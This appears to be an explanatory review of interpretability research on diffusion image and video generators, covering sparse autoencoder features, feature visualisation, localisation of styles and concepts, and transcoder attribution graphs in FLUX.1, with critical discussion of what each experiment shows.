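The researchers trained 150 dictionaries for two diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three kinds of sparse autoencoder and five ways of preparing the activations. They tested editing on 1,000 cases, such as making a table wooden, and measured how much closer the target region came to the description. For comparison, they generated a second picture from a prompt that included the change, then made the edit using the whole difference between the two pictures' activations. With the best dictionaries, a single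 feature achieved 86% of the gain from this comparison edit on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives.

So one direction, found from a few words, can have most of the effect of the whole difference in activations. But the test used SigLIP 2 to find the feature, choose the best strength for each picture, and score the result, so any quirk of SigLIP 2 could inflate the apparent success. Testing a random direction, with its best strength chosen in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best of several attempts.

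### Making a picture that excites a feature

Examples can show only what a collection happens to contain. Feature visualisation instead constructs an input that excites a feature as strongly as possible. Researchers developed it for networks that classify pictures, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted it to latent diffusion models in May 2026. They choose a denoising step $t$ at which the feature is often active, then adjust a latent $z$ by gradient ascent to increase

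$$f_i\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t\right)-R(z)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of picture and noise in the denoiser's input at step $t$. The penalty $R$ discourages latents that the image decoder can't decode properly. After 100 rounds, the decoder turns $z$ into a picture.

The search easily goes wrong because some patterns of fine noise activate a feature strongly but don't look like anything. Szokalski and Modrzejewski avoided this by smoothing the gradient, shifting and rotating the latent slightly in each round, and, most importantly, starting from a picture made by turning the feature up during ordinary generation. Without that starting picture, the search produced noise for every feature they tried.

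Visualisation can suggest an interpretation that a person might miss by looking only at example pictures. The pictures that activated feature 9984, for instance, had no object or texture in common. But the optimised images for this feature consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the example pictures turned out to share that diagonal composition.

The diagonal interpretation is only a suggestion, however. The optimised images raised the feature's activation to between 7 and 10.6, while ordinary pictures reached at most 3 to 4, so the optimised images may show how the feature behaves outside its normal range. The researchers also chose the settings by eye, and for feature 14, stronger shifting and rotation changed a muddy texture into something like cables. All the results come from one layer of one model. One could test the interpretation by generating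 ordinary scenes with and without diagonal compositions and checking whether the feature's activation differs between them.

### What the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary reproduces only part of each activation, including in image generators. With 5 to 20 active features, Surkov and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for 43% to 79% of the variation in the activations. Tinaz and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for 37% to 65% of the variation in activations computed with a prompt. The missing part could be unimportant detail, or it could include properties that no feature represents.

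Surkov and colleagues measured the effect on pictures by replacing one block's contribution with its reconstruction. They describe the changes as minor. For the captioned block at $k=10$, the average colour difference per pixel was about 65 out of a possible 765. But in their editing experiments, both groups added features to the original activation and kept the part that the dictionary did not explain. This gives cleaner pictures, but a successful edit is then no evidence about what the dictionary missed.

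For language models, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses the replacement test to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's prediction error. The test feeds the reconstruction through the rest of the model. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the limit was lower than the error from guessing every word with equal probability, which is a weak standard. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that whether people can understand the features is a separate question.

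Accurate reconstruction isn't enough either. One of the dictionaries that Xu and colleagues trained on Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variation while using 1.5% of its features, but only 0.5% of the features they sampled were active in enough pictures to enter the search index.

### Would another dictionary have different features?

The training objective can favour a split that does not match the properties people have in mind. In the example with two neurons, suppose fur and snow often appear together in the same proportions because many pictures show polar bears. A single feature pointing along (2.2, −0.4) would reproduce those activations with one coefficient instead of two. The penalty on active features favours this, so the dictionary may acquire a polar-bear feature, and its fur feature may then not activate on polar bears. A larger dictionary allows more such splits. SAEBench,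 the standard set of tests for language-model dictionaries, includes a separate test for absorption, a failure in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one that should also apply.

In image generators, Tinaz and colleagues often found several features active on the same region, such as the food in a bowl. They suggest that each may capture a different aspect of the region, such as being food or being round. They also found features that respond only to a corner or an edge of the picture, whatever it shows. These may exist only because the dictionary has to use a fixed number of features, even when there aren't enough meaningful ones.

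Random differences between training runs are a further problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of a dictionary on the language model Gemma 2 2B, three times each with different random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, the top-scoring variant was different for each seed. This instability in the scores doesn't directly show that the features differ between runs, though nothing in the training objective guarantees that two runs will find the same ones.

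A score is also useless if a dictionary that has learned nothing does well on it. Chanin found that two SAEBench scores, at some settings, got worse as training went on, so a barely trained dictionary would score higher than a fully trained one. Both scores measure what happens when an experimenter removes selected features. Chanin concludes that these two tests are faulty, which doesn't mean dictionaries are worthless, and found another test, based on probes, to be fairly reliable. This evidence comes only from language models. The image-generator studies described here compare features with neurons, chance or whole activations. A dictionary of random directions would be a stricter control.

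### Labels based on the strongest examples

Most of these studies name a feature based on the pictures that activate it most strongly, which can make it look more specific than it is. A feature whose top ten pictures all show roses may also respond to red cloth, more weakly but far more often.

Surkov and colleagues checked for a related problem in SDXL Turbo, where a feature may be inactive even when the prompt matches its caption. For each captioned feature, they generated pictures from the 100 prompts most similar to its caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of pictures from random prompts. So the captions are informative, but the feature was still inactive in 40% of the pictures from similar prompts. Some captions may be too broad, and the generator may have ignored some prompts.

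Tinaz and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it also counts weaker activity. But it can only give features the names of objects that the labelling networks recognise, so the researchers chose their style features partly by inspecting top examples.

### Do working interventions answer the objections?

Researchers who use these dictionaries can reply that turning up a feature produces the predicted change. This is a good answer to the objection that the labels are just made up to fit a few pictures. The most convincing case is moving objects to a chosen quarter of the image, because the prediction was specific and the success rate expected from guessing was known.

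It is a weaker defence of the claim that a dictionary lists the units the network itself uses. Steering with whole activations works very well too, as both Surkov and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found, and it needs no dictionary. The strength of the changes matters as well. In one experiment, Surkov and colleagues altered features in proportion to their natural activity:

$$h'=h+\beta\,s_i f_i$$

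Setting $\beta=-1$ would remove a feature. To turn features off in a picture of a sloth at a barbecue, the researchers used $\beta=-6$, which sets each feature to minus five times its natural strength. Tents and strings of lights disappeared as predicted, but the network was processing activations it might never produce on its own. Seeing the objects disappear at $\beta=-1$ would be better evidence that the network had been using those features.

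A feature's effect on the output can also differ from the content that activates it. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski amplified feature 9984, the pictures showed no consistent diagonal. Xu and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who drew a similar distinction in language models between features that respond to a concept and features that produce it.

Finally, interventions can't settle how a dictionary should divide activations into features. In the polar-bear example, adding the single feature at the right strength makes exactly the same change to the activation as adding fur at 1 and snow at 2. The resulting pictures would be identical, so they couldn't show whether the network treats a polar bear as one thing or two. That depends on whether later layers respond to fur and snow separately.

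## Tracing how the network computes an image

Whether a generator treats a polar bear as one thing or two depends on what its later layers do with the activations they receive. A mechanistic explanation, which describes the computation and can be used to predict new cases, has to cover that step. Kim and colleagues found such an explanation for their modular arithmetic network.

Most research on large generators has addressed the easier question of where in the network a style or an object is located. "Layers 8 and 9" could be a complete answer, but it would not explain what those layers do.

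### Looking for the place that holds a style

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, searched Stable Diffusion for the layers that hold knowledge such as an artist's style. They first generated a picture from a prompt that named an artist and recorded every layer's activations. In a second run, they added noise to the vector for the artist's name, which ruined the style. In a third, they kept the noise but copied in one layer's activations from the first run at every denoising step. If the style came back, they counted that layer as one that holds it.

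Different layers throughout the U-Net restored different properties of the image. Its first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, every property could be restored from a single place, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. The researchers then edited that layer so that the encoder would process one phrase as if it were another. The edit took less than a second and removed artists' styles, but the same edit to the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers did not remove them.

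A layer's activations also contain the results of the layers before it, so copying them restores more than that layer's own contribution. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole encoded prompt, restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture. Information about the prompt evidently passes through those layers, but the network may store what it learned about Van Gogh's brushwork elsewhere.

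The method also failed on newer generators. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single decisive layer in the text encoders of SDXL and DeepFloyd. They then tested the cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same prompt, by removing the artist's name from the prompt given to a few neighbouring layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove a style. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three were enough for style and five for objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from four generators and confirmed the expected change in 92.6% of their judgements.

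Yet the 2023 study had found that cross-attention layers mostly did not matter. Both results can be right, because restoring a layer tests whether it is sufficient, while depriving it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a style appears only if two layers both supply it. Restoring either layer alone does nothing, which makes both seem unimportant, but depriving either one removes the style, which makes both seem essential. The style's location therefore depends on the test used. In DeepFloyd, location also changed with the prompt. Prompts about the British monarch depended on layers starting at the sixth, and prompts about the President of the United States depended on layers starting at the twelfth.

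In diffusion transformers, the spread varies with the model and the subject. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, ranked the blocks of PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA by how much a word adds to the image tokens:

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\rVert$$

Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention that image position $i$ gives to word $j$ in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the word's value, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into its output. This measure includes the word's value, which a plain attention map leaves out. The researchers then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman". In PixArt-α, doing this in four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles they tested. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's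 took about 12. In FLUX, knowledge of animals was more spread out than knowledge of celebrities or copyrighted characters.

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to stereotypes. They generated pictures in FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3 from pairs of prompts with the same starting noise, and swapped one layer's output at a time. They trace bias to a few layers, which they call "semantic binding hubs". They suggest a role for each group of hubs, such as extracting stereotyped concepts from the prompt, but don't explain how the hubs carry it out.

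### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Editing one layer can remove Van Gogh's style from a generator's images even if the style is stored elsewhere in the network. The edit may block that information as it passes through the layer, or add something new that overrides it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located, using a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. When they instead used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as training the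 whole model to be truthful. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked just as well when edited alone, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes. The success of the simple edit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness resides in the chosen heads.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), an earlier study of language models, compared damage-and-repair results with how well edits worked at each layer. Those results explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone.

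This weakens the 2023 image study's best evidence, that the edit worked in one layer of the text encoder and failed in the others. Wang and Veitch saw the same contrast until they improved the edit. To show that this layer differs from the others, someone would have to optimise an edit for each of the other layers and find that those edits still failed.

Stopping a generator from depicting a concept also does not necessarily remove the concept from the network, because editing the text encoder does not change what the U-Net learned about it.

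### Replacing layers with transcoders

To learn how the network computes an image, and not only where it represents things, one has to follow features from one layer to the next. *DifFRACT*, by Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, does this for FLUX.1-Schnell, the four-step version of FLUX.1. Each of the model's 19 double-stream blocks contains an attention layer and two MLPs, which are small networks that process each position separately. One MLP handles the image tokens and the other handles the text tokens. A sparse autoencoder can list the features entering and leaving an MLP, but it can't directly show how one set produces the other, because the MLP mixes them nonlinearly.

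A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output through a large dictionary of features:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, $z$ holds the feature activations, most of which are zero, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is what one feature adds to the output. As in *TIDE*, the network first rescales $x$ by amounts that depend on the denoising step.

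The researchers trained 32 transcoders, covering both MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, and on average between 82 and 605 of them were active at an image position, depending on the block. In the blocks where the researchers compared the two, transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better. When all 32 transcoders replaced the MLPs at once, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original ones. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

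### Making the contributions add up

Transcoders alone don't make the network easy to trace. Attention weights depend on the activations, and between layers the network divides activations by a measure of their spread. A change in one feature can therefore alter the effect of all the others.

So the researchers traced one prompt at one denoising step, and held constant whatever would stop the effects from adding up. They ran FLUX.1 once, recorded the attention weights and the divisors, and treated both as fixed. They also recorded each transcoder's error and added it back, so that the replacement matched the original on this input. As long as the same features stay active, only additions and multiplications by constants remain. The value $h$ of a target feature before the ReLU is then

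$$h-b=\sum_i z_i\,w_i+E+I$$

where $b$ is a constant, $z_i$ is the activation of an earlier feature, and $w_i$ is its fixed weight on the target along all the routes that the frozen attention allows. $E$ is the contribution of the transcoders' errors, and $I$ that of the inputs, which are the noisy latent and the encoded prompt.

One backward pass through the frozen network gives every term in the sum. The features in the sum have their own causes, but tracing every feature would take too long. The program therefore traces the 50 features that seem to influence the target most, updates its ranking and repeats until it has made 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 processor. The program counts the features it found but never traced as another kind of error.

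The graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature appears separately at each position. Combining each feature's nodes across positions reduces this to about 900. The program then keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence in each stream, plus all the error nodes, and drops the weakest connections. The median graph still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections. People then have to read it, group similar features and guess at a mechanism.

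### The white stop sign

When asked for "a white stop sign on the road", FLUX.1-Schnell usually draws a red one. The researchers traced what activates an image feature in block 10 that responds to red regions of any object. Features on the words "stop sign" that the network associates with red things increase its activation. Features for white, the requested colour, reduce it, but not enough to make the sign white.

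In a made-up example, the "stop sign" features contribute +3.6 to the red feature, the "white" features contribute −2.4, and everything else contributes +0.8. The sum is 2.0, so the red feature is active. Without the "stop sign" features, the sum would be −1.6 and the red feature would be off. The graph therefore suggests that an intervention should target the associations that activate the red feature as well as the feature itself.

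To test this, the researchers intervened during ordinary generation and let attention change in response. They used 30 starting noises for each of three prompts: the stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate. Suppressing only the red feature produced the requested colour in fewer than half of the pictures. When they also suppressed three associated text features from the graph, the requested colour appeared in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures, depending on the prompt.

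"Suppressing" understates the intervention, which multiplied each activation by −80. As with the sloth picture of Surkov and colleagues, this probably takes the network far outside its normal range. The experiment shows that these features can control the colour, but it is weaker evidence that their ordinary activity makes the sign red.

### Does the graph choose better features?

Changing four features might simply work better than changing one, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison. Every method changed the red feature and three others, and the methods differed only in how they chose the other three. The researchers used eight prompts with 30 starting noises each, and one annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

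| Features changed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three that are often active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the requested colour more often than co-activation, 82.1% against 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph had a clearer advantage in destroying fewer objects, with a gap of 7.9 percentage points. When a vision-language model judged the same pictures, that gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

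The averages also depend heavily on single prompts. The graph's features destroyed the object in about 33 of 240 pictures, and 30 of those came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". Perhaps a strawberry is no longer recognisable without its red associations. Because there were only eight prompts, one more like this could have reversed the ranking.

The results from two other generators are more favourable, though the vision-language model was the only judge and the figures cover pictures that were red before the intervention. In FLUX.1 [dev], the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. They destroyed the object in 7.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the success rates were 65.7% for the graph's features and 41.4% for co-activation, but the graph's features still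 destroyed a third of the objects.

### From the prompt to the picture

The graphs also show how the source of influence changes during generation. The researchers traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps and measured how much of the influence in each graph came from the text stream and how much from the image stream. They later repeated this on the other two generators at matching noise levels. The text stream's average share was:

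| Noise level | FLUX.1-Schnell | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The high share at the start is expected, since the image stream then contains only noise. How fast the share changes is more informative. In both versions of FLUX.1, most of the change happens before the noise level has fallen by a quarter, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 relies on the text for much longer.

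An experiment on FLUX.1-Schnell supports this account. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures (72.2%), while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. This agrees with the earlier studies in which only early changes moved an object. It also offers an explanation, which is that by the later steps the network relies mainly on what is already in the image.

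### Suppression, position, number and negation

A graph can contain negative connections, which a list of active features would not show. In one graph, a text feature that responds to "dog" had many negative connections to features for cats. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Inverting the cat-suppressing text feature alone never produced a cat, while doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The combined test used a weaker setting for the dog features, so the researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of the suppressor.

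For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of an image feature for red included text features for "left". Swapping the two objects in the prompt replaced these with features for "right". Strengthening the "right" features and inverting the "left" ones moved the red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of cases. So this version of FLUX.1 has features that control position, even though FLUX.1 [dev] does badly on GenEval's position task. A model can score low on a behavioural test even when it has a mechanism for the task that works some of the time.

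Counting seems to fail for a different reason. When a prompt asked for five apples, text features for several numbers from two to eight were active together. Across prompts for five objects, the generator drew an average of 5.31. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.05. But amplifying those for "five" also raised it, to 6.44. The network appears to represent larger and smaller numbers without representing exactly five.

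The prompt "a room without a cat" shows that an image generator can represent information but hardly use it. Text features for emptiness respond to the word "without", yet the cat usually appears anyway. Amplifying those features increased the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to only 12.5%. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed it every time.

### How much a graph leaves unexplained

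Each graph covers only one feature at one position and step. Even at 82 active features per position, a single picture would have more than five million image features to explain across the 16 blocks and four steps. At 40 minutes per graph, computing them all would take one processor about 400 years.

The graphs are also incomplete as accounts of their own targets. Because the contributions have to add up to $h-b$, one can calculate how much of it each part of the pruned graph supplies:

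| Source of the target's value | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| Traced features | 46% | 84% |
| Errors, including untraced features | 30% | 4% |
| Inputs | 12% | 6% |
| Lost to thresholds and pruning | 12% | 7% |

The red feature behind the stop sign is an image feature, and a typical graph for an image feature explains about half of that feature's value through named features. This figure is useful because most explanations of neural networks include no estimate of what is missing.

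The graph could also be wrong about the original network even if the sum is right, because the frozen version is a simplification. To check this, the researchers removed single features from the original FLUX.1-Schnell and measured the effect on other features. The rank correlation between these effects and the graphs' predictions averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. The graphs are therefore a useful but far from exact guide to which features affect which.

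A larger gap is that the method takes the attention weights as given. A graph can show that the word "white" influenced a position, but not why that position attended to "white" so weakly. If a generator colours the wrong object because it attends to the wrong word, the cause lies in the attention weights, which the method does not explain.

The tracing also covers only the first 16 of the network's 57 blocks. The last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks run normally. The effect of every intervention passes through them before it reaches the picture, and the graphs don't show what happens to it there.

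Tracing a feature sometimes leads only to a similar feature earlier in the network. The researchers found image features in block 12 for cast shadows, the edges of shadows, and reflections in water and mirrors, which one would hope to find in a network that represents a scene's geometry. But when they traced the reflection feature, they found that by far its largest source was another reflection feature one block earlier. Suppressing that earlier feature removed or weakened reflections with less damage to the water, so the graph helped them find a better way to control reflections. It is still unknown how the network determines where a reflection belongs, and finding a feature for shadows likewise doesn't explain how the network casts them.

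The researchers also found the successful examples by searching through about 150 graphs by hand. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later test succeeded, which protects against the worst selection bias. But the examples still favour mechanisms that people can recognise, and it is unknown how much of the network's computation consists of such mechanisms.

### Video generators

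Research on the internals of video generators is at an earlier stage. Esmati and colleagues' probes can read from a video generator's activations whether an event is physically possible, but they do not trace how the network computes that information.

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, intervened in two video generators, Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B. They searched for the text encoder layer in which a concept is easiest to separate from other content, then used a sparse autoencoder to subtract the concept there. The best layer differed between concepts. For Wan2.2, this intervention reduced the share of frames showing a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8%. The denoiser's parameters stayed the same, so the result concerns how the encoder represents the words "French horn", not how the generator draws the instrument or keeps it consistent between frames.

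Neither study describes a circuit for motion. Describing one would require identifying, for example, which features encode a ball's speed in the opening frames and how they determine its position in later ones. The tracing method in *DifFRACT* should in principle extend to video generators with separate text and video MLPs and attention over both, though a clip has many more positions to trace than a still image. The method's main limitation, its treatment of attention, would also matter there because attention connects one frame to another.
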